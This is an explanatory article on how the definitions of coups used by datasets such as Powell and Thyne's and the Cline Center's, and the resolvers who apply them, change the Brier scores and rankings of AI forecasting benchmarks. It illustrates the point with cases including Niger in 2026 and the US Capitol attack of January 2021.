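# How Definitions of Real-World Events Change the Scores of AI Forecasting Benchmarks

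## How does an AI forecasting benchmark decide whether a forecast was right?

An AI forecasting benchmark tests how well AI models predict real events. Researchers give a model questions about the future, the model returns a probability for each, and the researchers compare those probabilities with the outcomes once they are known. Some benchmarks run live, on events whose outcomes are not yet known. Others, called backtests, ask questions as of a past date and withhold all later information from the model, so researchers can score the forecasts immediately.

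The basic unit of a benchmark is the forecasting question. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) defines it as a yes-or-no statement with a resolution rule that names the source that determines the answer. One of its questions, dated 1 July 2026, was whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first reported for the previous quarter. The figure that the Office for National Statistics released on 13 August determined the answer.

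No statistics office keeps an official count of coups, so a benchmark that includes the question "Will there be a coup in country X this year?" needs someone to decide what counts as a coup and whether one took place. Both decisions affect the score, but the final ranking doesn't show them.

### From the wording to the ruling

On the night of 28 to 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger attacked the airport, presidential palace and state broadcaster in the capital, Niamey. Loyal troops and Russia's Africa Corps put down the uprising, and General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had taken power in a 2023 coup, stayed in office. Suppose a benchmark had asked on 1 January whether Niger would have a coup that year.

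The writer of a forecasting question starts with the wording and then adds resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as yes, by when, and according to which source. This resolution source might be a dataset, a newspaper or an official body. Vague questions fail at this step. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives its users "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and suggests instead asking what score the country will get in a named annual report.

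The model then produces a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes how one system at the investment firm Bridgewater does this. Several AI agents search the news independently, and each proposes a probability. A supervising agent runs further searches to resolve their disagreements, often by looking up how frequently similar events happen. A statistical correction then moves the combined probability away from 0.5, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to it. Separate runs on the same question can produce quite different probabilities, and the paper lists starting from the wrong event frequency as one cause.

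When the year is over, a resolver applies the criteria. The resolver can be a person, a vote or an AI system. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators resolve questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three copies of an AI agent with web access resolve 1,499 questions, and brought in a different model when the three disagreed.

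A question's resolution is the ruling of yes or no. A resolver can also annul a question, withdrawing it without an answer so that it affects nobody's score. An expert who checked 100 of the questions from Bosse and colleagues by hand wanted to annul three because data were missing. A US government shutdown had stopped one data series, and the permitted sources did not publish the figures required for the other two questions. According to Bosse and colleagues, Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. Some annulments are planned. Metaculus' *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America* had two versions, one that would count if the United States attacked Venezuela before 2026 and one that would count if it did not. The attack happened, so Metaculus annulled the second version. The first resolved yes.

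### The Brier score

Most benchmarks grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the question is ruled a yes and 0 if it is ruled a no. Researchers average the score over all the questions, and lower is better. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *ForecastBench* that an uninformed forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25, which makes a convenient baseline.

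| Forecast | Score if the answer is no | Score if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |

In the Niger case, if "coup" means that the soldiers took power, the answer is no, and a model that forecast 0.1 gets an almost perfect score of 0.01. If failed attempts count, and the resolver decides that 29 August was one, the answer is yes and the same model scores 0.81, more than three times as bad as the score for a forecast of 0.5. A second model that forecast 0.7 scores 0.49 under the first definition and 0.09 under the second. The ranking of the two models reverses, although neither forecast has changed and nobody disputes that Tchiani is still in office.

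Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report their real beliefs. Suppose the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so the best policy is to report one's real belief. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. The formula also shows how much hedging worsens the score. Alur and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.85 for which a language model answers 0.6, which adds 0.25², or about 0.06, to the expected score. This assumes that p and q refer to the same event. A model that reports an honest probability of a successful coup gets a worse expected score if the resolver counts attempts.

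Some leaderboards rescale or adjust Brier scores, without changing the resolver's yes-or-no decision on each question. The Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √(mean Brier score)), so a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the five leading AI systems all scored between 57 and 58, and the best of them removed only about 31% of the squared error of a constant 0.5 forecast. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has ranked its entrants by a version of the index that also adjusts for each question's difficulty, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). The adjustment subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty.

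### Base rates and rare events

The base rate is the share of comparable questions whose answer is yes. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realized coups between 1945 and early 2026, or about six a year worldwide. With some 190 present-day states, the base rate for coups is roughly 3% per country per year.

Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions of the form "Will there be a coup in X this year?" and three resolve yes. A forecaster who knows nothing about any of the countries and answers 0.03 every time gets a Brier score of 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.029, where lower is better. That is far better than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time. A second forecaster gives the ten most fragile governments a probability of 0.3 each and the rest zero. All three coups are among those ten, and the forecaster scores 0.021. This is only 0.008 better than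 the first forecaster's score, despite the second forecaster's much greater insight into which countries were at risk.

*Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* calls the first forecaster, who gives every question the same probability, the base rate judge, and treats that forecaster's score as a measure of the uncertainty built into the questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes the usual way to adjust for this uncertainty, a skill score, which expresses a forecaster's improvement over the constant forecast as a fraction of the constant forecast's score. By that measure, the second forecaster is 28% better than the first.

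A raw Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. In the question set of Bosse and colleagues, 29.1% of the answers were yes, so always forecasting 29.1% would score about 0.21. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134. That is a much worse score than the 0.029 of the coup forecaster that knew nothing, but it reflects far more skill.

The base rate for coups depends on which events count as coups. Besides successful coups, the Cline Center's registry lists 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. Successful and attempted coups together average about eleven a year worldwide, and adding conspiracies raises the rate to about fourteen. A model that looks up how often coups happen can find either of these rates or the lower one for successful coups alone.

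The period matters as much. In April 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting programme that has since closed, opened the question *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa*, with a horizon of six months. Its background note listed nine coups since 2020. These occurred in six of the ten calendar half-years from 2020 to 2024, so a forecast of 0.6 looks reasonable. But the latest was in August 2023, and the crowd's final forecast was 0.28. In October 2025 an elite army unit seized power in Madagascar and the question resolved yes, for which a forecast of 0.28 scores 0.52.

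### Where a definition gets in

The RAND question shows how wording can make it clearer or less clear what counts as a coup. It quotes a definition from Powell and Thyne (2011), in which a coup overthrows a country's chief executive, but it also counts "self-coups", in which a leader who came to power legally stays on by illegal means. The criteria are wider than the quoted definition because a self-coup doesn't overthrow the chief executive. They also allow for mercenaries who work for someone inside the state, but exclude civil wars and popular uprisings. Other questions use different criteria. Orrery's *China coup attempt before 2027?* reproduces a market's rules, under which a plot that the government says it foiled counts only if credible independent sources widely report it and call it a coup attempt.

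The second way that definitions enter a question is through the codebook of its resolution source, the document that sets out an event dataset's definitions and coding rules. A question that names the dataset takes on all of these, including those its writer never read. Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive, and they treat it as a success if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Their 2011 article does not classify the events of 1959 in Argentina as a coup, because military pressure forced out President Frondizi's cabinet but Frondizi remained in office. Under these rules, the answer to the Niger question depends on whether the soldiers were trying to remove Tchiani. Under the Cline Center's rules, even a plot that never left the planning stage can be listed, as a conspiracy.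 If a question says only "coup, according to" one of these lists, the event that forecasters have to predict depends on which list it names.

Using news reports as the resolution source does not avoid this problem, since journalists have no codebook. On 29 August, the German broadcaster DW published *Niger's defense ministry says soldiers attempted mutiny* (DW, 2026). Two days later, it called the event a failed coup in *Niger's failed coup exposes cracks in the military* (Cascais and Barry, 2026).

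Last, the resolver has to interpret both the question and the source, and even ordinary words can be ambiguous. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. As the date approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant, and the two parties needed an arbiter. AI resolvers also disagree. The three used by Bosse and colleagues were not unanimous on 131 of the 1,499 questions, and two of them, given identical instructions, differed from each other on 70, even though the questions had already passed an automated check for ambiguity.

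### Four disagreements that look alike

Two records for the same country and year may differ for separate reasons, which a spreadsheet doesn't show. Each reason needs a different fix.

| What is wrong | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree about the concept | Chad, 2021: the army installed the dead president's son against the constitution; the US government declined to call it a coup, while the RAND Forecasting Initiative counted it | A choice of definition, made in advance |
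| The facts are uncertain | Niger, 2026: it is unclear whether the soldiers meant to topple Tchiani | Evidence of what they intended |
| Somebody made a clerical error | The Cline Center attached the label "conspiracy" to the wrong event in one release of its data | A correction |
| The coders later revised their judgement | The Cline Center moved a Brazilian case of December 2022 from attempted coup to conspiracy | A rule on which release of the data counts |

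Chad is a nearly pure case of the first kind, because the dispute is over the word "coup" and hardly at all over what happened. The word mattered in practice because, according to the RAND note, calling the events a coup would have required Washington to halt security aid to an ally.

The events in Niger are harder to classify. An AFP report in New Vision, *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* (2026), asks whether this was a simple mutiny or an attempted coup, and notes that the mutineers never made a public statement. The Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) finds that the choice of targets points to a coup attempt, while the defence minister spoke only of a show of bad temper and avoided the word "coup". It adds that the soldiers may have changed their aims during the day. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of military coups, calls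 the events a failed coup in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Better evidence about the soldiers' plans would probably reconcile these accounts, but if the plans changed during the fighting, the definition of a coup attempt would still have to specify how long an aim must last before it counts.

A changed entry in a new release may correct an error or reflect a change in the coders' judgment, and users can easily confuse the two. The Cline Center's mistaken "conspiracy" label lasted one week in February 2026. The event's identifier, which combines a country code and a date, points to Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025, the day soldiers seized power there. Anyone who used that release to resolve a question during that week could have recorded a plot instead of a coup. The RAND question's resolution note also contains an error. It dates the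 Madagascar coup to "Sunday, 12 September 2025", but that day was a Friday, and the question closed on Sunday 12 October. The error affected no scores, but a program that read the note literally would have dated the coup a month too early.

Revision is the harder of the two to guard against, since revising entries is part of the coders' job. Powell and Thyne recorded the fighting in Niger as a coup attempt on the day it happened, called the entry tentative, and warned that they would substantially revise their data in the following weeks.

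### Why coups

All four problems can affect questions about wars, protests or epidemics, but they are easier to measure with coups. Coups are consequential, so forecasters want to predict them and benchmark writers have reason to include them. They are rare enough that a single contested case can be a large share of the yes answers in a question set. Several teams have also compiled worldwide lists under written rules, so the same country and year can be looked up in four places, which is possible for few other kinds of political event. Besides the lists from Powell and Thyne and the Cline Center, there is Colpus, by Chin, Carter and Wright, and Marshall and Marshall's *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015* (2016), which defines a coup as a forceful seizure of executive authority from within the ruling elite.

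The teams are not fully independent. The first release of the Cline Center's data drew on five earlier collections, and 47 of the 67 events the center added on 10 February 2026 came from Colpus. This borrowing makes the lists agree more than separate research would, which limits what comparing them can prove. It can also show exactly where teams disagree, as in 2025, when the Cline Center reviewed the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and added 66 of them to its own list.

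## What counts as a coup in each of the main datasets?

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, by Powell and Thyne, compares the definitions of a coup in 14 earlier studies. Several counted only soldiers as perpetrators, others allowed civilians or mercenaries, and one was broad enough to include legal interventions. The comparison led Powell and Thyne to doubt the political scientist Claude Welch's 1970 description of a coup as a sharp, clear event that is easy to date.

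Five datasets matter most for writing questions about coups now. Powell and Thyne's list starts in 1950, and the Cline Center's broader registry starts in 1945. The Center for Systemic Peace publishes a list whose rules appear in Marshall and Marshall (2019), *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*. Colpus, which Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, separates coups that change the ruling coalition from those that only change the leader. Archigos, described by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza in *Introducing Archigos*, lists leaders rather than coups and records how each national leader since 1875 gained and lost office.

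The table below compares the datasets' rules. To show how the Colpus distinction works in practice, it uses the detailed coding rules from *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, an earlier study of dictatorships that sorted coups in the same way. Colpus's own rules may differ on some points.

| | Powell and Thyne | Cline Center | Marshall and Marshall | *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* | Archigos |
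|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Chief executive | Chief executive, or another branch with control over national policy | Executive authority and office | The leader who really rules | The leader who really rules |
| Perpetrators | Military or other elites inside the state | Anyone | A faction of the ruling or political elite | At least one serving member of the military or security forces | Anyone |
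| Overt act needed? | Yes; no plots | No; plots have their own label | No; plots have their own labels | Yes; no plots | The leader must lose office |
| Auto-coups | No | Yes, as a type of coup | Separate column, not coups | No | No |
| Popular revolts | No | Yes, as a type of coup | Not coups | No | Irregular exits |
| Foreign force | Only in a supporting role | Yes, as a type of coup | Separate column, not coups | Only if a serving soldier takes part | Separate category for direct removal |
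| Time in power needed for success | Seven days | None | One month | None | None |
| Population floor | None stated | None stated | 500,000 | None stated | None of its own |
| Data run to | August 2026 | Early 2026 | 2021 | 2006 | 2015 |

### Who can be overthrown, and by whom

Powell and Thyne count only attempts to remove the chief executive, because a wider rule would include milder forms of pressure on a government. They therefore exclude the events of December 1964 in South Vietnam, when military leaders dissolved the High National Council and the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders but did not try to remove President Phan Khac Suu.

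Powell and Thyne word even this narrow rule inconsistently, referring to the "sitting executive" in the article and the "sitting head of state" in the accompanying codebook. Thailand's head of state is the king, so the codebook, read literally, would exclude the army's removal of Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006, although the article mentions Thailand's then-recent coup as an obvious example. A resolver who had only the codebook could wrongly rule that the removal was not a coup.

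The Cline Center sets a wider target. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022), a statement about the attack on the US Capitol, gives five conditions that an event must meet:

1. Some person or group initiated it.
2. The target has meaningful control over national policy.
3. There is a credible threat to the leaders' hold on power.
4. The perpetrators use illegal or irregular means.
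5. The effort is organised, which rules out purely spontaneous acts.

An attack on a legislature can count as a coup even if nobody tries to remove the president, because the target only needs to have meaningful control over policy.

Powell and Thyne take a middle course between scholars who counted only coups by the armed forces and those who counted coups by any organised faction. They require the perpetrators to be elites within the state, which excludes civil wars and revolutions, where most participants have no government post. The perpetrators don't have to be soldiers, because civilians in government often start a coup and the army then decides whether it succeeds. In 1962 an attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed because he couldn't win enough support in the military. A dataset restricted to military coups would tend to miss failures like his, and a forecaster who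 used it would overestimate how often coups succeed.

Marshall and Marshall's phrase, a faction within the "ruling or political elites", seems broader, since an opposition politician can belong to the political elite without holding a state post. The Cline Center has no such requirement. It acknowledges that other researchers might call an outside group's attempt to take power an insurgency, and it leaves the choice to users, who can filter events by type.

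*Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* has the strictest rules. At least one perpetrator must hold a rank in the regime's military or security forces at the time, so soldiers who defected earlier don't count. The study therefore excludes two events that Powell and Thyne list as successful coups. One is the 1979 overthrow of Jean-Bédel Bokassa in the Central African Republic, when French paratroopers helped David Dacko, who had already broken with the regime, to replace him. Its place on Powell and Thyne's list is also surprising, given their rule that foreigners may only play a supporting role.

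A definition that requires a soldier probably excludes fewer events than one that requires an insider. In *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026), a dataset covering 1950 to 2020, soldiers led most coups and civilians led only a small number.

### Plots that may never have existed

Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours for two reasons. Large news organisations often ignore them, so coders can't record them reliably, and governments have an incentive to invent or exaggerate them as an excuse for repression. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, but nobody had tried to take power, and it is unclear whether anyone would have. Powell and Thyne therefore count an event only if there was a visible move to claim power, and they exclude attempts that first come to light as allegations in a trial.

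Marshall and Marshall have the same worry but keep the events, coding plots that the authorities discovered separately from plots that officials merely alleged. They warn that governments often use allegations to justify repressing opposition leaders. They consider their list of successful coups comprehensive, their coverage of failed attempts good, and their coverage of plots more questionable.

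The Cline Center classifies a conspiracy as an attempted coup if the plotters act against the target and fail. It also requires at least two sources for each event. This guards against stray reports but works less well against invented plots, since two newspapers can repeat the same government announcement.

Overt attempts can also be fake. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* has a variable that marks an attempt as staged when the leader is the only source of evidence and opponents accuse the leader of orchestrating it to get rid of rivals. Users can then drop these cases. Powell and Thyne's main list has no such variable, so users have to accept or reject each attempt based on its source.

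### When the leader breaks the rules

Calling a leader's own power grab a coup is an old use of the word. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *A Coup at the Capitol?*, trace this use to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 applied the word to bold and unlawful acts that princes undertook for the supposed common good. After the French Revolution, writers used it for acts both by and against rulers. Twentieth-century scholars, faced with waves of military takeovers, came to concentrate on acts against rulers.

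Powell and Thyne follow the modern usage and exclude auto-coups, because nobody is trying to unseat the executive. They removed 52 such events from the earlier lists they had merged. Marshall and Marshall record auto-coups in a separate column of their annual data, under a heading that marks them as not coups. The Cline Center counts them because its definition covers more targets than the executive, and a president who disables the legislature has displaced a branch of government. Its data include, for example, King Gyanendra's takeover of Nepal's government in February 2005.

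A question worded "including auto-coups" is still ambiguous because definitions of an auto-coup differ. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, points out that existing definitions mix up leaders who expand the powers of their office with leaders who stay in it too long. Zhu reserves the term for incumbents who refuse a required handover, and finds 110 attempts between 1945 and 2024, 87 of them successful. The Cline Center's definition covers leaders who expand their powers by illegally assuming extraordinary ones or seizing those of other branches. Gyanendra fits the Cline Center's definition but not Zhu's, because he was a hereditary king with no fixed term. The RAND question on Africa, which counted leaders who stay on by illegal means, was closer to Zhu's definition.

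The act also has to be illegal, or at least irregular. In 2008, during mass protests, Thailand's General Anupong bluntly advised Prime Minister Somchai to step down. Powell and Thyne consider this lawful political pressure rather than a coup. The Cline Center has a category for forced resignations, but it applies only if the leader faces an imminent threat of illegal removal, so Richard Nixon's resignation in 1974 doesn't qualify.

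The public uses the word "coup" differently from these datasets. In the forum by Powell and colleagues, Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba found that one of the peaks in Brazilian searches for "golpe de estado" came in March 2016, during the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff. Marshall and Marshall list her removal among the forced changes of leadership that are not coups. Smith and Borba argue that people use the word partly because it sounds grave and expresses outrage. This is a reason for caution when a question depends on whether the media "widely describe" an event as a coup.

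### Crowds, rebels and foreign armies

Powell and Thyne don't count the fall of Uganda's Idi Amin in April 1979 as a coup, because a foreign army, from Tanzania, drove him out. They do count the 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, because Iranians carried it out, though it would have been unlikely without the CIA. Marshall and Marshall also exclude Amin's fall, which they list with other invasions. They keep separate lists for rebel victories and coerced resignations.

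The Cline Center includes many such events and assigns each one or more types. *List of coups and coup attempts*, a draft by the Wikipedia user SamuelRiv, quotes the ten types from the center's codebook for the data up to 2019.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Military | Soldiers outside the government act; police, security forces and retired officers don't count |
| Dissident | A small group of discontented people acts, such as former leaders, legislators, clergy or civilians |
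| Rebel | An armed group that has broken with the government and is fighting it acts |
| Palace | A faction inside the government acts, such as ministers or members of a ruling junta |
| Foreign-backed | A foreign power is the force behind the event, often with local partners |
| Auto-coup | The chief executive disables other branches or illegally takes extraordinary powers |
| Forced resignation | The chief executive resigns under an imminent threat of illegal removal |
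| Popular revolt | Mass unrest topples the leader, or elites remove the leader irregularly to placate the public |
| Counter-coup | Members of the old regime remove the new leaders within a month of a successful coup |
| Other | The perpetrators are unknown or fit no other type |

The draft's copy of the Cline Center data lists a successful rebel coup on 27 September 1996, the day the Taliban captured Kabul. It also lists a successful foreign-backed coup on 12 February 1998, when Nigerian troops took Freetown and ousted Sierra Leone's military ruler. Marshall and Marshall list both events but say that neither was a coup. A base rate calculated from the center's total of realized coups therefore includes some civil wars and foreign interventions, unless the events are filtered by type. The center records whether foreign governments were involved but not which ones, so even filtered data can't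 settle a question about a coup backed by a particular country.

### How long the plotters must hold on

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet Union deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days. Powell and Thyne classify this as a failed attempt because they count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They took this threshold from earlier scholars and concede that it is somewhat arbitrary.

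Powell and Thyne also considered a definition from the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane, under which a coup succeeds if the conspirators install a government of their own choosing. They find this theoretically stronger but hard to apply, because it assumes that plotters want to govern. The officers who overthrew Mauritania's president in 2005 held elections and barred members of the military from standing. To classify such a case by O'Kane's test, a coder would need to know what the conspirators wanted, and coup leaders nearly always claim to want democracy and freedom. Powell and Thyne's own rule, that the perpetrators must hold power for seven days, can be applied without knowing their motives. Their current web page widens the rule slightly by also counting cases where the perpetrators' "agents" control power for the seven days. This should cover officers who govern through a civilian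 they appointed.

Marshall and Marshall require the new executive to exercise effective authority for at least a month. They don't give a specific reason for that length, but it suits their definition, which demands a substantial change in the old regime's policies as well as its leadership, and a week is a short time in which to show a change of policy. The definition doesn't fit their own list well, because the list includes failed coups, which change neither leadership nor policy.

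The Cline Center's codebook, as SamuelRiv quotes it, counts a coup as realized (successful) once the target is gone or can no longer direct the government, even if the plotters never take control of the state. In April 2002, for example, Venezuelan officers removed President Hugo Chávez, and loyal troops restored him within about two days. The center's data list a realized coup on 12 April and a realized counter-coup on 13 April. Under Powell and Thyne's rule, the removal of Chávez was a failed attempt, and their dataset records no successful coup during the crisis.

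A threshold can also delay confirmation past a question's deadline. If soldiers seize power on 28 December and the question closes on 31 December, the coup can't qualify as successful until 4 January under Powell and Thyne's rule, or until late January under Marshall and Marshall's. The question writer has to say whether the date of the seizure or the date of confirmation counts.

### Small countries

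Marshall and Marshall cover only countries that have reached a population of more than 500,000. According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Data Page*, the same threshold applies to the center's data resources in general, which left 167 countries in 2021. Using a common set of countries makes it easier for the center to match successful coups with its Polity ratings of how democratic each country is, and so to see which coups caused a collapse or a sharp move towards autocracy. If a benchmark uses this list to resolve its questions, a question about a coup in a country below the threshold can only resolve no. São Tomé and Príncipe, for example, has fewer than 250,000 people, so a coup there would not be listed.

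### Whether the coup changes who rules

All the rules so far cover whether an event was a coup and whether it succeeded. Chin and colleagues also distinguish leader reshuffling coups, in which the coup-makers want to preserve the ruling coalition under a new leader, from regime change coups, in which they want to change the coalition substantially.

The distinction between regime change coups and reshuffles matters for prediction. Poverty is one of the best-established predictors of coups, but Chin and colleagues found that it predicts only regime change coups. Forecasters who pool the two kinds will underestimate how strongly poverty is linked to regime change and wrongly expect more reshuffles in poor countries. A single base rate for "coups" also combines different risks, such as a junta replacing its own chairman and junior officers toppling a king.

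*Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* has a fairly simple rule for classifying successful coups. Its coders use an existing dataset of autocratic regimes to check whether the whole regime fell along with its leader. The 1985 coup against Nigeria's military ruler, Muhammadu Buhari, counts as a reshuffle because military rule continued. A coup in which one officer replaces another and promises elections is also a reshuffle, because nobody knows at the time whether the elections will take place.

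Failed attempts are harder to classify because the coders have to judge what would have happened if the plotters had won. They consider, for example, whether the plotters were junior officers, relatives of the leader, members of the leader's ethnic group or people from outside the elite. In April 1970, Colonel Octave Cayard led three Haitian Coast Guard ships in shelling the National Palace. The coders classified this as an attempted regime change, partly because President François Duvalier had sidelined Cayard's branch of the military. In 1989, four officers kidnapped General Prosper Avril, Haiti's military ruler, and offered the presidency to another general. The coders classified that as a failed reshuffle.

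According to the study, these decisions are partly subjective. They also require coders to infer what the conspirators intended, which is the problem that led Powell and Thyne to count days. Inferring intent from observable facts about the plotters is more disciplined than taking their speeches at face value, but two careful coders could still disagree. A benchmark question limited to regime change coups would therefore be more informative than one about coups in general, but more open to dispute when an attempt fails. Readers can at least check the reasoning behind a label in the *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État* (2022), a companion to Colpus that, according to John Chin's *Publications* page, has narratives of each attempt from 1946 to 2021.

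### Leaders instead of events

Archigos, the dataset by Goemans and colleagues, starts by identifying the person who actually held power in each country, a step that doesn't use the word "coup". This person is normally the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential or mixed system, and the party chairman in a communist state. The effective ruler doesn't have to hold the formal title, however. For example, Rafael Trujillo remained the Dominican Republic's effective ruler from 1938 to 1942 although someone else was president.

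The dataset records how each leader entered and left office. An entry can be regular, irregular or imposed by another state. An exit can be regular, irregular, a direct removal by another state, or a natural death, which includes suicide. An exit is irregular if it breaks the country's explicit rules and established conventions. For leaders who lost office after 1918, the dataset subdivides irregular exits into ten categories, including popular protest, rebels and domestic military actors, each with or without foreign support.

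Goemans and colleagues treat foreign involvement much as Powell and Thyne do. They count something like a successful invasion as direct removal by another state. They classify a leader's exit as irregular rather than foreign if domestic forces carried out the coup, even when a foreign government is known to have orchestrated it, as in Iran in 1953 or against Salvador Allende in Chile.

"Irregular transitions" include many events that are not coups. Assassinations by lone individuals count, and Goemans and colleagues deliberately avoid judging an assassin's real motive. Coups make up only somewhat more than half of the roughly 145 irregular exits that Zhu counts in the data between 1945 and 2015. The category also excludes failed coups and auto-coups, because the leader stays in office.

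A question writer must also choose whether to count irregular exits or irregular entries. When a leader loses power irregularly and a designated successor takes over under the constitution, the exit is irregular but the successor's entry is regular. By these rules, John F. Kennedy's assassination was an irregular exit and Lyndon Johnson's succession was a regular entry. The question "Will there be an irregular change of leader?" would then resolve yes if it counts exits and no if it counts entries.

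Version 4.1 of Archigos, available on the project's page, *Archigos. A Data Base on Leaders 1875*, ends on 31 December 2015, so it does not cover the events in live benchmarks. A backtest could use the data, and the almost 900 pages of case descriptions are useful for checking how the coders handled a disputed transition. A question about 2027 could use the Archigos definitions, but someone else would have to apply them.

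## How do the datasets code the same events?

Under the rules compared so far, one dataset can include an event that another omits, or two can label it differently. A contested case is an event that at least two datasets or resolvers code differently. This section uses eight events to check how well the rules explain the actual entries: two Middle Eastern crises of the 1960s, the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and five African crises since then. Some entries for the recent events remain unconfirmed, and the best guide to those is each dataset's rules and its treatment of similar cases.

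### The US Capitol, January 2021

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election victory. Members of Congress fled, the National Guard helped clear the building, and Congress finished the certification that night. Trump left office on 20 January.

The Cline Center's *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* (2021), published two days later, provisionally answered "maybe" to whether the attack was an attempted coup. The event met three of the center's five criteria, because somebody had initiated it, Congress has real control over national policy, and the threat was credible. The other two were undecided because researchers didn't yet know whether the attackers wanted to change who controlled the government or only to disrupt its work, or how far they had organised in advance.

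If the attack was not a coup attempt, the Cline Center would class it as a politically motivated attack in a second dataset, which covers political unrest. The center would not class it as a riot, because that dataset counts only spontaneous events as riots and many participants had reportedly come armed and planning for violence. The evidence of planning did not yet establish an attempted coup, which required a plan to seize power.

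Less than three weeks later, the Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Coup* (2021) resolved both open points. After studying court documents, first-hand accounts, videos and photographs, researchers concluded that one or more groups in the crowd had planned and equipped themselves for violence. They also concluded that one or more groups meant to take over Congress's power to certify the election and so keep Trump in office after 20 January. The center classified the event as an attempted dissident coup, its label for a coup attempt by a small group of discontented people. An organised part of the crowd was enough for this classification, whatever most of the crowd wanted.

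In its January ruling, the Cline Center said that clear evidence of involvement by the executive branch would make the event an attempted auto-coup as well. On 15 December 2022 it added that label, citing sworn testimony to the House committee that investigated the attack. Scott Althaus, the center's director, told Phil Ciciora of the University of Illinois News Bureau that in January 2021 his team had known only that Trump encouraged the attackers. By the end of 2022 it had reviewed more material on this case than on any other in the registry.

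The data release of 15 December dropped the "dissident" label by mistake, so the data did not match the announcement until the Cline Center restored the label a week later. The event now has both labels.

| Date | Cline Center's ruling |
|---|---|
| 8 January 2021 | Possibly an attempted coup; two of five criteria undecided |
| 27 January 2021 | Attempted dissident coup |
| 15 December 2022 | Attempted dissident coup and attempted auto-coup |
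| 22 December 2022 | Same ruling; the data file regains the missing "dissident" label |

These labels can matter to a forecaster who wants a base rate. According to Althaus, 16% of the dissident coup attempts in the registry succeeded, compared with 56% of military attempts and 75% of auto-coups. An event with two labels belongs to two groups with very different success rates. The auto-coup figure is uncertain because it rests on only 40 entries, and it may be too high if failed auto-coups attract less notice than successful ones.

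Powell and Thyne do not count 6 January as a coup attempt. Powell (2023) explained why in *Why We Don't Call January 6 a Coup*, replying to the political scientist Paul Poast. Poast had argued that the event had the traits scholars look for in a coup, such as an insider's involvement and advance planning, and that reluctance to use the word showed a bias in favour of the United States. Powell answered that Poast had left out the most important trait, which is that a coup targets the incumbent. On 6 January, the plan was to keep the incumbent, Trump, in power.

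In response to the charge of bias, Powell pointed to Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire, who tried to overturn the 2010 election, and Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia, who refused to accept defeat in 2016. Coup researchers did not generally call either case a coup. Powell also argued that the distinction matters in practice, because advice on preventing coups usually aims to strengthen the incumbent against challengers, which would be the wrong remedy when the incumbent is breaking the rules.

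Powell's reply is a good defence of consistency, but it does not show that the Cline Center is wrong. The center's definition allows a legislature to be the target and the incumbent to be the perpetrator. The dispute is over whose power has to be under attack, so more evidence about what Trump did cannot settle it. The crowd is a separate problem under Powell and Thyne's rules, which require perpetrators from within the state, because most of the people who entered the building had no government post.

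Accounts conflict on how the Center for Systemic Peace coded the events after the 2020 election. In 2022 Powell and colleagues reported that the center regarded Trump's actions as an auto-coup, which it does not count as a coup. A year later, Powell wrote that the center's coup list included 6 January as an attempted coup. The center may have changed its coding, or it may have recorded the event in both its coup list and its separate annual file.

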